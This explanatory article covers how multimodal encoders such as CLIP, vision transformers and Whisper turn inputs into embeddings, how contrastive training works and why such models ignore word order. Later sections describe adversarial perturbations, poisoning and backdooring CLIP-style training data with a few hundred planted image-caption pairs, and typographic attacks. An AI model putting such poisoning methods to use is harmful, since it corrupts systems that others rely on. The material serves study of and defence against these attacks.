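# Embeddings and multimodal encoders, and the failures that arise where they are joined

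## How text, images, sound and video become vectors

A multimodal AI system accepts more than one kind of input, or *modality*, such as text and photographs or speech and video. Examples include chat assistants that read screenshots and photo libraries that people search by typing a phrase. Nearly all of these systems depend on *encoders*, neural networks that turn an input into one or more vectors (ordered lists of numbers) called *embeddings*. The rest of the system receives only the embeddings, not the original pixels or sound. Most systems give each modality its own encoder and then join the encoders, either to one another or to a language model, a network trained to predict text. Some failures start inside an encoder, when it discards information. Others arise at the joint, where vectors from one modality are used in a place built for another, and attackers can exploit both kinds of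 failure.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A single number inside an embedding seldom stands for anything a person could name. The information lies mostly in where an embedding points relative to others, because training moves inputs that ought to count as alike towards the same direction. Engineers usually measure likeness by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from -1 to 1. To get it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product) and divide by the two lengths:

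$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "dog" be (3, 4), "puppy" (4, 3) and "invoice" (4, -3), all of length 5. The dot product of "dog" and "puppy" is 12 + 12 = 24, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 25, gives a similarity of 0.96. For "dog" and "invoice" the dot product is 12 - 12 = 0, so the vectors are at right angles and their similarity is 0. For "puppy" and "invoice" it is 16 - 9 = 7, which gives a similarity of 0.28.

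Doubling "dog" to (6, 8) would not change these results, because cosine similarity ignores length. Many systems therefore scale every embedding to length 1 first, so that the dot product equals the cosine. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, does this (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). A score of 0.96 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores from the same encoders, not as a probability.

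### Text

A tokeniser cuts text into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has one row in an embedding table, a matrix whose entries are learned in training, and that row is the token's first vector. The table of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*), or roughly a billion numbers in total. The table of Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 rows of 5,376 numbers each.

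A lookup ignores context. "Bank" gets the same row whether the text is about a river or a vault, an example from *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The *transformer* adds context. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design for machine translation, and it now underlies most encoders for every modality.

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between vectors by an operation called attention. From every vector the layer computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with trained matrices. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, scales the results, and applies the softmax function, which converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix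 form, with one row per token and $d_k$ entries in each key:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In "the boat hit the river bank", if "river" gets a large weight at the position of "bank", the new vector there contains a good deal of "river". After a few layers, it has moved well away from the vector that "bank" would get beside "vault". After attention, a small network processes each vector separately. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six such layers in their encoder. For a sentence of *n* tokens, each layer takes in *n* vectors of 512 numbers and outputs *n* vectors of the same size.

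Attention alone does not account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three vectors in a different order. The usual remedy is to add to each token's embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves and found that learned position vectors did about equally well.

All this helps only when the text provides context. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. A text encoder given only the word "crane" cannot distinguish between them. This problem arose in CLIP when class names were used as captions.

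### Images

A photograph has no words to look up. The obvious substitute, one vector per pixel, costs too much, because attention compares every vector with every other: a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels and so about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image *H* pixels high and *W* wide, in patches of side *P*, gives

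$$N = HW/P^2$$

patches. With 16-pixel patches the 224-pixel image becomes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, and the pairs drop to 38,416.

Each image patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. One trained matrix, shared by all patches, maps those numbers to a vector of the width the transformer uses, which is 768 in the smallest model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built and 1,280 in the largest. The network then adds position vectors and runs an ordinary transformer. This *vision transformer* starts with almost no built-in knowledge that images have two dimensions. Its position vectors number the patches in one sequence, so it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. On datasets of ordinary size, it did somewhat worse than the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision, which scan an image with small filters and so are built to relate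 nearby pixels. With 14 million to 300 million training images, it matched or beat them.

Finer patches or larger images mean more vectors. CLIP's strongest version takes images 336 pixels on a side in 14-pixel patches, which makes 576.

### Sound

A microphone records air pressure as a long row of numbers. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, takes audio in 30-second segments at 16,000 numbers per second, so each segment starts as 480,000 numbers (Radford, Kim et al., 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*).

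The first step, which involves no learning, turns the recording into a *spectrogram*, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Software slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing by spacing them more finely at low frequencies than at high ones. A 30-second recording produces 3,000 columns of 80 values. The spectrogram keeps the strength of each frequency but drops the phase, which is each wave's position in its cycle, so some information is lost before the sound reaches a neural network.

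Two small convolutional layers then turn the columns into vectors, and the second moves in steps of two, which halves the count. Whisper's first transformer, the encoder, therefore receives 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, with 384 numbers each in the smallest model and 1,280 in the largest. A second transformer, the decoder, writes the transcript from the encoder's output. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts from the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) calls Whisper the most prominent case of "weak supervision", which here means that the transcripts were not guaranteed to be correct.

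A spectrogram is a kind of picture, so an image encoder's method also works on it. *Omni-C* (Lau, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) treats a spectrogram as an image with one colour channel and cuts it into patches.

### Video

The main difficulty with video is the amount of data. Ten minutes at 30 frames per second contain 18,000 frames, which at 196 patches per frame would produce about 3.5 million vectors. Systems therefore encode only a sample of the frames. Sampling one frame per second leaves 600 frames and 117,600 vectors, and the image encoder can process each frame as if it were a photograph. Events that happen entirely between two sampled frames don't reach the encoder.

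Keeping a video's frame vectors in sequence, with position vectors to mark the time, preserves the order of events but makes the input long. Averaging them into one vector takes little compute but loses the order. If the encoder processed each frame separately, a clip of a door opening gets exactly the same embedding as the same frames played backwards. Some encoders instead cut the video into blocks that each cover an area of the picture over a few frames, so that a single vector can represent a short movement.

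### One vector or many

A transformer encoder produces a sequence of vectors, but many applications need just one for the whole input. Reducing the sequence to a single vector is called *pooling*. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra trained vector, the class token, in front of the patches and use its final state to represent the image. CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 76 tokens, uses the final state at the end-of-text marker. Another common method is to average the vectors at all positions.

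Pooled vectors make search practical. A photo library can store one per picture and compare them all with the vector of a typed phrase. The price is room. In the smallest vision transformer the 196 patch vectors together hold 150,528 numbers, which happens to be exactly how many colour values the image has. The pooled vector holds 768. (Room for everything does not mean that the sequence keeps everything, since training rewards only what helps with the training task.)

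Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the number of entries in a pooled vector also limits which combinations of documents a search can return. Suppose each document's embedding is a single number, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the score is the query's number times the document's. A positive query ranks documents 3 and 4 highest, and a negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest. No query can return any of the other four possible pairs as its top two. More dimensions allow more combinations, but for any fixed dimension and enough documents, there are some that no query can return. Weller and colleagues built a dataset of very simple text queries to test this limit, and leading embedding models failed on it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) cites the result as a reason to doubt that larger models alone will fix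 retrieval. The experiments used text, but the geometric argument applies to embeddings of any modality.

### What an encoder throws away

An encoder is useful because it ignores some differences between inputs. Two photographs of the same lizard in different light, for example, should get nearly the same embedding. But nobody specifies which differences to ignore, and networks learn to ignore many that people find glaring.

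Some of this follows from counting. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, write the encoder as a function *f* from *m* input numbers to *n* output numbers and look at a small change Δ to an input *x*:

$$f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+J\Delta$$

Here *J*, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. When *m* is larger than *n*, *J*Δ is zero for changes in some directions, so to a first approximation those changes leave the embedding the same. For a 224×224-pixel colour image and a pooled vector of 768 numbers, there are at least 149,760 independent directions of this kind. A tiny change in certain other directions moves the embedding a long way.

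Salman and colleagues found both effects in CLIP and in ImageBind, a later encoder for several modalities. With full access to the models, they altered images too slightly for the eye to notice, yet the embeddings matched those of unrelated pictures. ImageBind's unmodified classifier then put the altered image in the same class as the unrelated one. They report the same outcome for every image they tried.

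Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with noise and adjusted it until a network's internal values at a chosen layer closely matched those for a real photograph or spoken word. People then tried to identify the results, choosing among 16 object categories or 793 words. They often succeeded when the match was at an early layer. When it was at the last layers, their success fell to near chance for ten vision networks and dropped steeply for two speech networks, although the networks still classified the adjusted noise as the original object or word.

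If two inputs produce the same vector at some layer, everything after that layer computes the same result for both, so later layers cannot recover the difference between them. The vectors in the experiments were very close but not identical, so a later layer could in principle magnify the remaining difference. In the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, however, inputs that matched closely at one layer also matched closely at the layers after it.

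One strong result suggests that text behaves differently inside a language model. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard random initialisation and training, a language model of the usual design gives different prompts different final vectors with probability one. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof depends on prompts being discrete, because a finite vocabulary and a limited length allow only finitely many prompts, whereas an image can be changed continuously into any other. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the parts of a transformer are not one-to-one for arbitrary inputs. The proof's guarantee is also weak, since two vectors can differ only in the fifth decimal place and still lead to the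 same answer.

### Adversarial perturbations

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to change a network's output. Salman and colleagues used such perturbations in their experiments. The size of a perturbation is usually limited by a cap on how far any single value may move. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. But the attacker may move all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image at once, each in whichever direction helps, and the small effects add up.

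The bound is an imperfect proxy for what a person would not notice, since a change of 8 steps can show as faint grain on a clear sky. Researchers also choose different bounds, so success rates from two studies are comparable only if the bounds agree. Feather and colleagues, for example, tested robustness at 4/255 for images and set a separate limit for sound, on the samples of the waveform. Written text has no equivalent bound, because a token cannot change by 3% and can only stay the same or become another token. An attacker who does not mind being noticed needs no bound in any modality.

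The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the network's trained values and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output, as Salman and colleagues did. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or compute the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which is known as *transfer*. A product may fall between the two if the company keeps its language model secret but uses an encoder that anyone can download.

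### Joining the encoders

Designers combine modalities in three main ways. The first is a *shared space*, in which contrastive training makes matching pairs, such as a photograph and its caption, more similar than mismatched ones, so that cosine similarity works across modalities, as in CLIP. The second is a *connector*, a set of trained layers that converts an encoder's output into vectors a language model can take in place of word embeddings. Lau and colleagues cite SALMONN, which attaches speech and audio encoders to a language model in this way. The third is *early fusion*, which uses one network for every modality from its first layers on. Omni-C goes part of the way, using a single transformer to process images, spectrograms and text in turn, though their embeddings still form separate clusters.

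## Training an image encoder and a text encoder into one space (2021)

In 2013 researchers at Google built DeViSE by training an image network to output a vector near the word embedding of the picture's label. The word embeddings had been learned from text alone and included words that weren't labels for any training picture, so DeViSE could make reasonable guesses about unfamiliar objects. For CLIP, released in January 2021, OpenAI trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, using pictures from the web and whatever text people had put beside them.

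### Captions instead of labels

OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet, without checking by hand whether each text described its image. To cover a wide range of subjects, its researchers searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

OpenAI first tried training a network to write out each caption, which was slow. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, a simpler network that only had to predict which words a caption contained, regardless of their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times faster. Replacing prediction with a matching task, in which the network picks the right caption out of a batch, made learning another four times faster, so OpenAI chose matching. Word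 order rarely matters in this task, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A trained matrix for each encoder then maps its vectors to the same number of dimensions as the other's, and the system scales every vector to length 1.

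The next operation computes the cosine similarity between every image and every caption. The resulting table has one row per image and one column per caption, or about 1.07 billion entries. The 32,768 entries on the diagonal belong to the real pairs. Training treats every other entry as a mismatch, although some are not. If two people each posted a photograph of a beagle, either caption may fit both pictures.

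Each row is now a multiple-choice question with 32,768 options: which caption belongs to this image? A softmax turns the row's similarities into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right caption. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, *N* for the number of pairs and τ for the *temperature*, the loss for image *i* is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

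Each column has a loss of the same form for the reverse task, picking the image that belongs to a given caption. The total loss is the average over all rows and columns. Training adjusts both encoders, the two matrices and the temperature to reduce it.

The temperature is needed because cosines range only from -1 to 1. Even if the right caption scored 1 and all 32,767 wrong ones scored -1, the right caption would get a probability of only about 0.02% without a temperature, because the small weights of the wrong captions add up. Dividing the scores by a small temperature first spreads them out. CLIP's temperature started at 0.07, and OpenAI did not let it fall below 0.01 because training became unstable below that.

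### The loss by hand

If all the mismatched captions have the same similarity to an image, the formula simplifies. With $s^+$ for the matched similarity and $s^-$ for the mismatched one, it becomes

$$\ell=\log\left(1+(N-1)\,e^{-(s^+-s^-)/\tau}\right)$$

If the temperature is 0.01, matched pairs have a similarity of 0.30 and mismatched pairs have a similarity of 0.20, each wrong caption weighs $e^{-0.10/0.01} = e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, times as much as the right one. With two pairs, there is one wrong caption and the loss is log(1.000045), or about 0.00005. With 32,768 pairs, the 32,767 wrong captions together weigh 1.49 times as much as the right one. The loss is then log(2.49), or 0.91, and the right caption gets a probability of 40%.

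| Pairs in the batch | Matched similarity | Mismatched similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| 32,768 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 32,768 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 32,768 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00007 |

A batch of two pairs is too easy to teach the encoders much, which is why OpenAI used such large batches. In the last two rows, raising every similarity by 0.60 leaves the loss unchanged, while lowering only the mismatched similarity, from 0.20 to 0.10, nearly eliminates it, although the photograph and its caption are no closer than before. So the loss rewards a margin between right and wrong captions, not closeness between an image and its own caption. Images and captions can therefore settle in separate regions of the shared space, which is called the *modality gap*.

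### Classifying with written labels

CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training. The user writes each category as a caption, such as "A photo of a beagle.", and the text encoder turns the captions into vectors. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and CLIP chooses the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The text vectors act as the weights of an ordinary classifier and need recomputing only when the user changes the categories.

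The wording of the labels affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous, as with "crane", and captions on the web are seldom one word long. Putting the name into "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 differently worded captions per class added another 3.5. OpenAI soon discovered that writing inside a picture can override what the picture shows, which is a drawback of comparing images with written labels.

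The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification. OpenAI uses the term to mean that the dataset is new to the model, though the kinds of objects in it may not be. CLIP's 400 million training images from the web certainly included many pictures of ImageNet categories such as beagles. An earlier zero-shot system, from 2017, reached 11.5%. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels, but the best supervised network at the time reached 88.4%.

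Zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets. It did poorly at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car, reading German traffic signs, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes that people without special training can do several of these tasks well, though not tumour detection.

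### ALIGN and SigLIP

Google's ALIGN used the same kind of loss as CLIP on more than a billion images and their alt text from web pages. Google filtered this data much more lightly than OpenAI had filtered CLIP's, relying on quantity to make up for the noise. The results from CLIP and ALIGN convinced the field that contrastive training on image-text pairs from the web worked at scale.

The softmax has a practical cost, because the probability of one caption depends on the scores of all the others in the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a separate yes-or-no question for each entry in the table: do this image and this caption belong together? Their model, SigLIP, minimises

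$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and -1 for any other, *t* is a learned scale that plays the part of $1/\tau$, and *b* is a learned bias.

The bias *b* offsets the imbalance between mismatched and real pairs at the start of training. Similarities are close to 0 at that point, so without a bias every image-caption pair, matched or not, would add log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. In a batch of 32,768, the mismatches for one image would add about 22,700 in total and its real caption only 0.69, so the first updates would do little except push everything apart. Zhai and colleagues started *b* at -10. The mismatches then add about 1.5 in total and the real pair about 10, so the first updates mostly pull real pairs together.

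CLIP's loss ranks the entries within a row or column of the table, whereas SigLIP's loss sets one similarity threshold, $-b/t$, for the whole table and pushes real pairs above it and mismatches below. Because *b* and *t* are learned, the threshold can take almost any value, so this loss doesn't force a picture and its caption to have the same embedding either. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP still has a modality gap.

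The sigmoid loss mainly reduced the computing resources needed for training. Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs on four of Google's chips with the sigmoid loss, compared with 2,048 with the softmax. The sigmoid also gave clearly better results with batches below about 16,000 pairs. Above that the difference shrank, and for both losses the benefit of larger batches levelled off at around 32,000. In one set-up they increased the batch to a million pairs and gained very little. Starting from an image encoder that was already trained, they reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet in two days on four chips.

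### The same words in a different order

A caption describes how things relate to each other as well as which things are present. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" use the same words, but only one is likely to match a photograph. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell such captions apart. Four specialists put together 400 examples, each with two captions that use the same words in a different order and one photograph for each caption. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

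Each model received three scores. The *text score* is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both photographs, and the *image score* is the share in which it picks the right photograph for both captions. The *group score* is the share in which it does both. Random scoring would get 25% on the first two, because each requires two correct choices with a 50% chance each. It would get one in six on the group score, because both correct photograph-caption pairs must score higher than both incorrect ones.

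| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scoring | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

CLIP got 32 of the 400 examples fully right. Thrush and colleagues also tested models whose layers mix text and image vectors before producing a score. None of the models they tested reached chance level on the image score or the group score.

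A model can do worse than chance on the image score if its text encoder barely reflects word order in its vectors. The two captions then get nearly the same vector, and whichever photograph fits that vector better scores higher with both. Suppose the plants-around-a-bulb photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.30 with the other, while the second photograph has 0.28 with its own caption and 0.27 with the other. Each photograph is more similar to its own caption, so the model succeeds on the text score. But both captions are more similar to the first photograph, so the model fails on the image score. Random scoring varies from one caption to the next, so it sometimes matches both captions to the right photographs.

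Winoground is small, and some of its examples test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. A low score therefore can't be attributed entirely to how a model handles word order.

Later models have done far better. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a score of 69.75 for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that accepts images. This rises to 91.38 under a second method, which adds up the model's scores for each of the two possible pairings and picks the higher total, using the knowledge that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two photographs. In the lightbulb example the correct pairing adds up to 0.59 and the swapped one to 0.57, so the similarities that failed the image score would pass under this method. A random guess would also be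 right half the time instead of one time in six. The people who scored 85.50 saw one photograph and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected that they would have done better if shown all four together. So 91.38 isn't good evidence that GPT-4.1 outperforms people at this task, though 69.75 is far above 8. GPT-4.1 also works very differently from two encoders whose outputs are compared by a cosine.

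### Bags of words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced ARO, a much larger test with more than 50,000 cases. A *bag of words* is the words of a text without their order. In two parts of ARO, a model chooses between a true caption and one with words swapped. The part on relations might pair "the dog is behind the tree" with "the tree is behind the dog", and the part on attributes might pair "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". In two further parts, the model chooses between a photograph's original caption and four scrambled versions of it.

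CLIP chose correctly in 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases, where guessing gives 50%. On the scrambled captions, where guessing gives 20%, it scored 46% on photographs from COCO and 59% on those from Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the tested models as having little or no preference for correct word order. That slightly overstates the result for CLIP, which scored more than twice as high as chance on the scrambled captions, but it still picked a scrambled caption about half the time, so it was not using grammar much.

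This weakness had gone unnoticed because researchers usually judged these models by retrieval, finding the right caption for a picture among thousands, or the reverse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in the retrieval tests and found that most models did only slightly worse. Cutting the pictures into nine tiles and shuffling them also had little effect. An ordinary collection has only one caption about a horse, a zebra and a river, so the three nouns are enough to find it.

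The same argument applies to training, because contrastive training is retrieval within a batch. In the last row of the worked example, the loss had already fallen to 0.00007 without any use of word order. If that batch also contained a caption with the right words in the wrong order, an encoder that ignores order would give it the same similarity as the true caption, 0.30, and the loss would rise to log 2, or 0.69. Web data almost never includes such a caption, so training puts little pressure on the encoders to learn the difference.

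Yuksekgonul and colleagues supplied the missing captions. They continued CLIP's training on COCO, adding to each batch a swapped version of every caption and pictures that closely resembled those already in the batch. Such examples are called *hard negatives*. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes, and its scores on scrambled captions rose to 86% and 91%. Its performance on ordinary classification and retrieval declined only slightly.

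### Two encoders that record the order and a match that ignores it

The low scores could mean that the encoders discard the information about which word goes with which, or that the embeddings contain this information but the comparison between image and text doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these possibilities in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using computer-generated scenes such as a red cube beside a blue sphere.

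When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was correct 58% of the time on one set of scenes and 50% on another. The encoders were then tested separately. CLIP was left unchanged, and simple linear classifiers were trained to identify the colour of a given object, such as a cube, from the embedding alone. On new combinations of object and colour in the first set, these classifiers were correct 96% of the time from image embeddings and 100% from text embeddings. Guessing among eight colours would be correct 12% of the time.

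Comparing CLIP with the 12% baseline somewhat overstates its advantage. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register which colours were present without tying them to objects, and the same kind of classifier still got 66% from their image embeddings and 85% from their text embeddings. With only two objects in a scene, knowing which colours are present narrows the choice a lot. CLIP still scores higher than these encoders, so its embeddings do record which colour belongs to which object. For images, though, its accuracy falls as scenes contain more objects, from about 90% with two to around 60% with many.

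The strongest evidence comes from a repair that left both encoders unchanged. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix to multiply the text embeddings before the comparison, using captions with swapped colours as hard negatives. Accuracy on the first set rose from 58% to 95%. A linear map can't add information that the text embeddings lack, so they must already have contained the colours in a form that was not aligned with the image embeddings. On real photographs, the same method raised the ARO relation score from 63% to 82%, about as high as NegCLIP's, but made classification of single-object pictures somewhat less accurate.

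This means that much of the failure arises where the two encoders are joined. But the study dealt mainly with attributes, and the matrix's success on two-object scenes doesn't guarantee that the embeddings contain everything a long caption expresses.

### How far the repairs carry over

A model trained on swapped captions can learn to reject them without using the image, because a caption like "The grass is eating the horse" is odd whatever the picture shows. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, uses wrong captions that are fluent and plausible to prevent this shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues found that NegCLIP scored 75% on SugarCrepe's swapped-word cases and CLIP scored 62%, a gain of 13 points. On COCO's scrambled captions, the gain was 38 points. NegCLIP did get better at matching captions to images, but by less than the ARO figures imply.

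*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) likewise argues that the gains from hard negatives in general often fail to carry over to slightly different tests. Its method uses no swapped captions. Instead, it breaks captions into smaller concepts and matches each with the relevant part of the picture. It reports improvements on all the compositional benchmarks tried and on most retrieval tests. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a fine-tuned CLIP that improves on the original by 14.4% on ARO relations and 21.9% on word order. On word order, it beats a CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning by 26.9%, which means that ordinary fine-tuning had made CLIP worse at word order.

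Longer descriptions remain hard. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested seven models at increasing levels of complexity, including NegCLIP, which was trained on hard negatives, and SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. Every model's scores fell at each step from level 3 to level 7.

### Poisoned pairs

Contrastive training treats whatever text comes with a picture as correct. Anyone who publishes pictures and text where a web crawler will find them can therefore add to the training data. An attacker could use this to plant misleading examples, which is called *poisoning*.

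*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) measured how many image-text pairs an attacker would need to plant in the training data to make a model misclassify images. The attacker could add a few pairs to the dataset but had no access to the training process or the finished model. The first attack aimed to make the model assign one particular picture to a wrong class that the attacker chose. It succeeded 40% of the time with three planted pairs in a dataset of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 planted pairs in a dataset of 15 million.

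The second aim was a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that gives the attacker's label to any picture containing a certain small pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, or 300 pairs in 3 million, produced a working backdoor half the time. Earlier comparable attacks on labelled datasets had needed to poison about 1% on average. Neither this attack nor the one with the first aim lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by a statistically significant amount, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed either.

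Carlini and Terzis planted 300 poisoned pairs in datasets ranging from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the backdoor worked about equally well in all of them. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs, so a larger dataset does dilute the poison somewhat when there is little of it. Larger networks were easier to backdoor than smaller ones. All of these results come from models far smaller than CLIP, trained on less than a twentieth of its data, so the number of poisoned pairs an attacker would need in a dataset of 400 million can only be extrapolated.

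Poisoned pairs are hard to detect because web data already contains many accidentally mismatched images and captions, and a poisoned pair looks like another one. Companies clean their data automatically, for example by removing duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis point out that these tools are meant to catch sloppy data, not an adversary who adapts to them. Checking hundreds of millions of pairs by hand would defeat the purpose of using web data.

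Embeddings offer a better way to detect a backdoor. In a backdoored model, two unrelated pictures that both contained the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls for defences that examine the embeddings as well as the labels. It also describes later attacks with more effective triggers and attacks on training shared by several parties. A defender who doesn't know the trigger still has to find the suspicious cluster among millions of pictures that are similar for ordinary reasons. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor that worked on written labels sometimes failed when they trained a new classifier on the same image embeddings. They could not explain the difference, and the encoder itself remained poisoned.

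## Writing in an image that overrides what it shows (from 2021)

Pictures on the web often contain writing, on signs, packaging, book covers and slides. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that its image encoder was learning to read, which OpenAI had not set out to teach it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that a word on a piece of paper can influence the encoder's output more than the object behind the paper.

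### Multimodal neurons

A *neuron* in an artificial network is one of the numbers a layer computes, and researchers study it by looking for inputs that make it large. Goh and colleagues found a neuron near the end of CLIP's image encoder that responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to a picture of the word "spider". They called it a *multimodal neuron*, after cells that neuroscientists described in the human brain in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. A face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, hardly responds to drawings or text.

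Many neurons in this late layer stand for something a person can name, unlike most numbers in a finished embedding. Goh and colleagues could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to pictures of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

The encoder therefore connects written words with meanings as well as with letter shapes. In another test, Goh and colleagues fed it pictures of single words, subtracted the average vector so that the shared white background would not count, and compared the results. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "gaming", "Nintendo" and "PlayStation". Some neurons also responded to "merci" and "danke", but they found no word in a non-Latin script that the encoder connected with its meaning.

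### Why captions teach an encoder to read

Captions often repeat words visible in the picture. The caption for a photograph of a bakery probably contains the name on the shop sign, and few of the other 32,767 captions in the batch will. An encoder that reads the sign can pick the right caption without recognising much else, so contrastive training rewards reading. Training on labels such as "bakery" rewards learning the names on signs much less.

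The contrastive loss may matter less than the captions. Goh and colleagues examined an early version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained to write captions instead of matching them to images, and its neurons seemed similar to those of the contrastive version. They explain that a text encoder naturally represents abstract topics, so an image encoder trained to match it learns visual counterparts of those topics. A neuron for a topic is then useful whether the topic appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word.

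### An apple labelled "iPod"

In OpenAI's best-known demonstration, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod (The Decoder, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*). OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, calls this a *typographic attack* and says it requires only pen and paper. The attacker needs no access to the model and does not try to hide the change.

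The choice of captions accounts for part of the error. If the only options are "apple" and "iPod", neither is a good description of an apple with a piece of paper on it labeled "iPod". Captions that mention the paper reduce the error considerably, so the embedding still contains some information about the apple.

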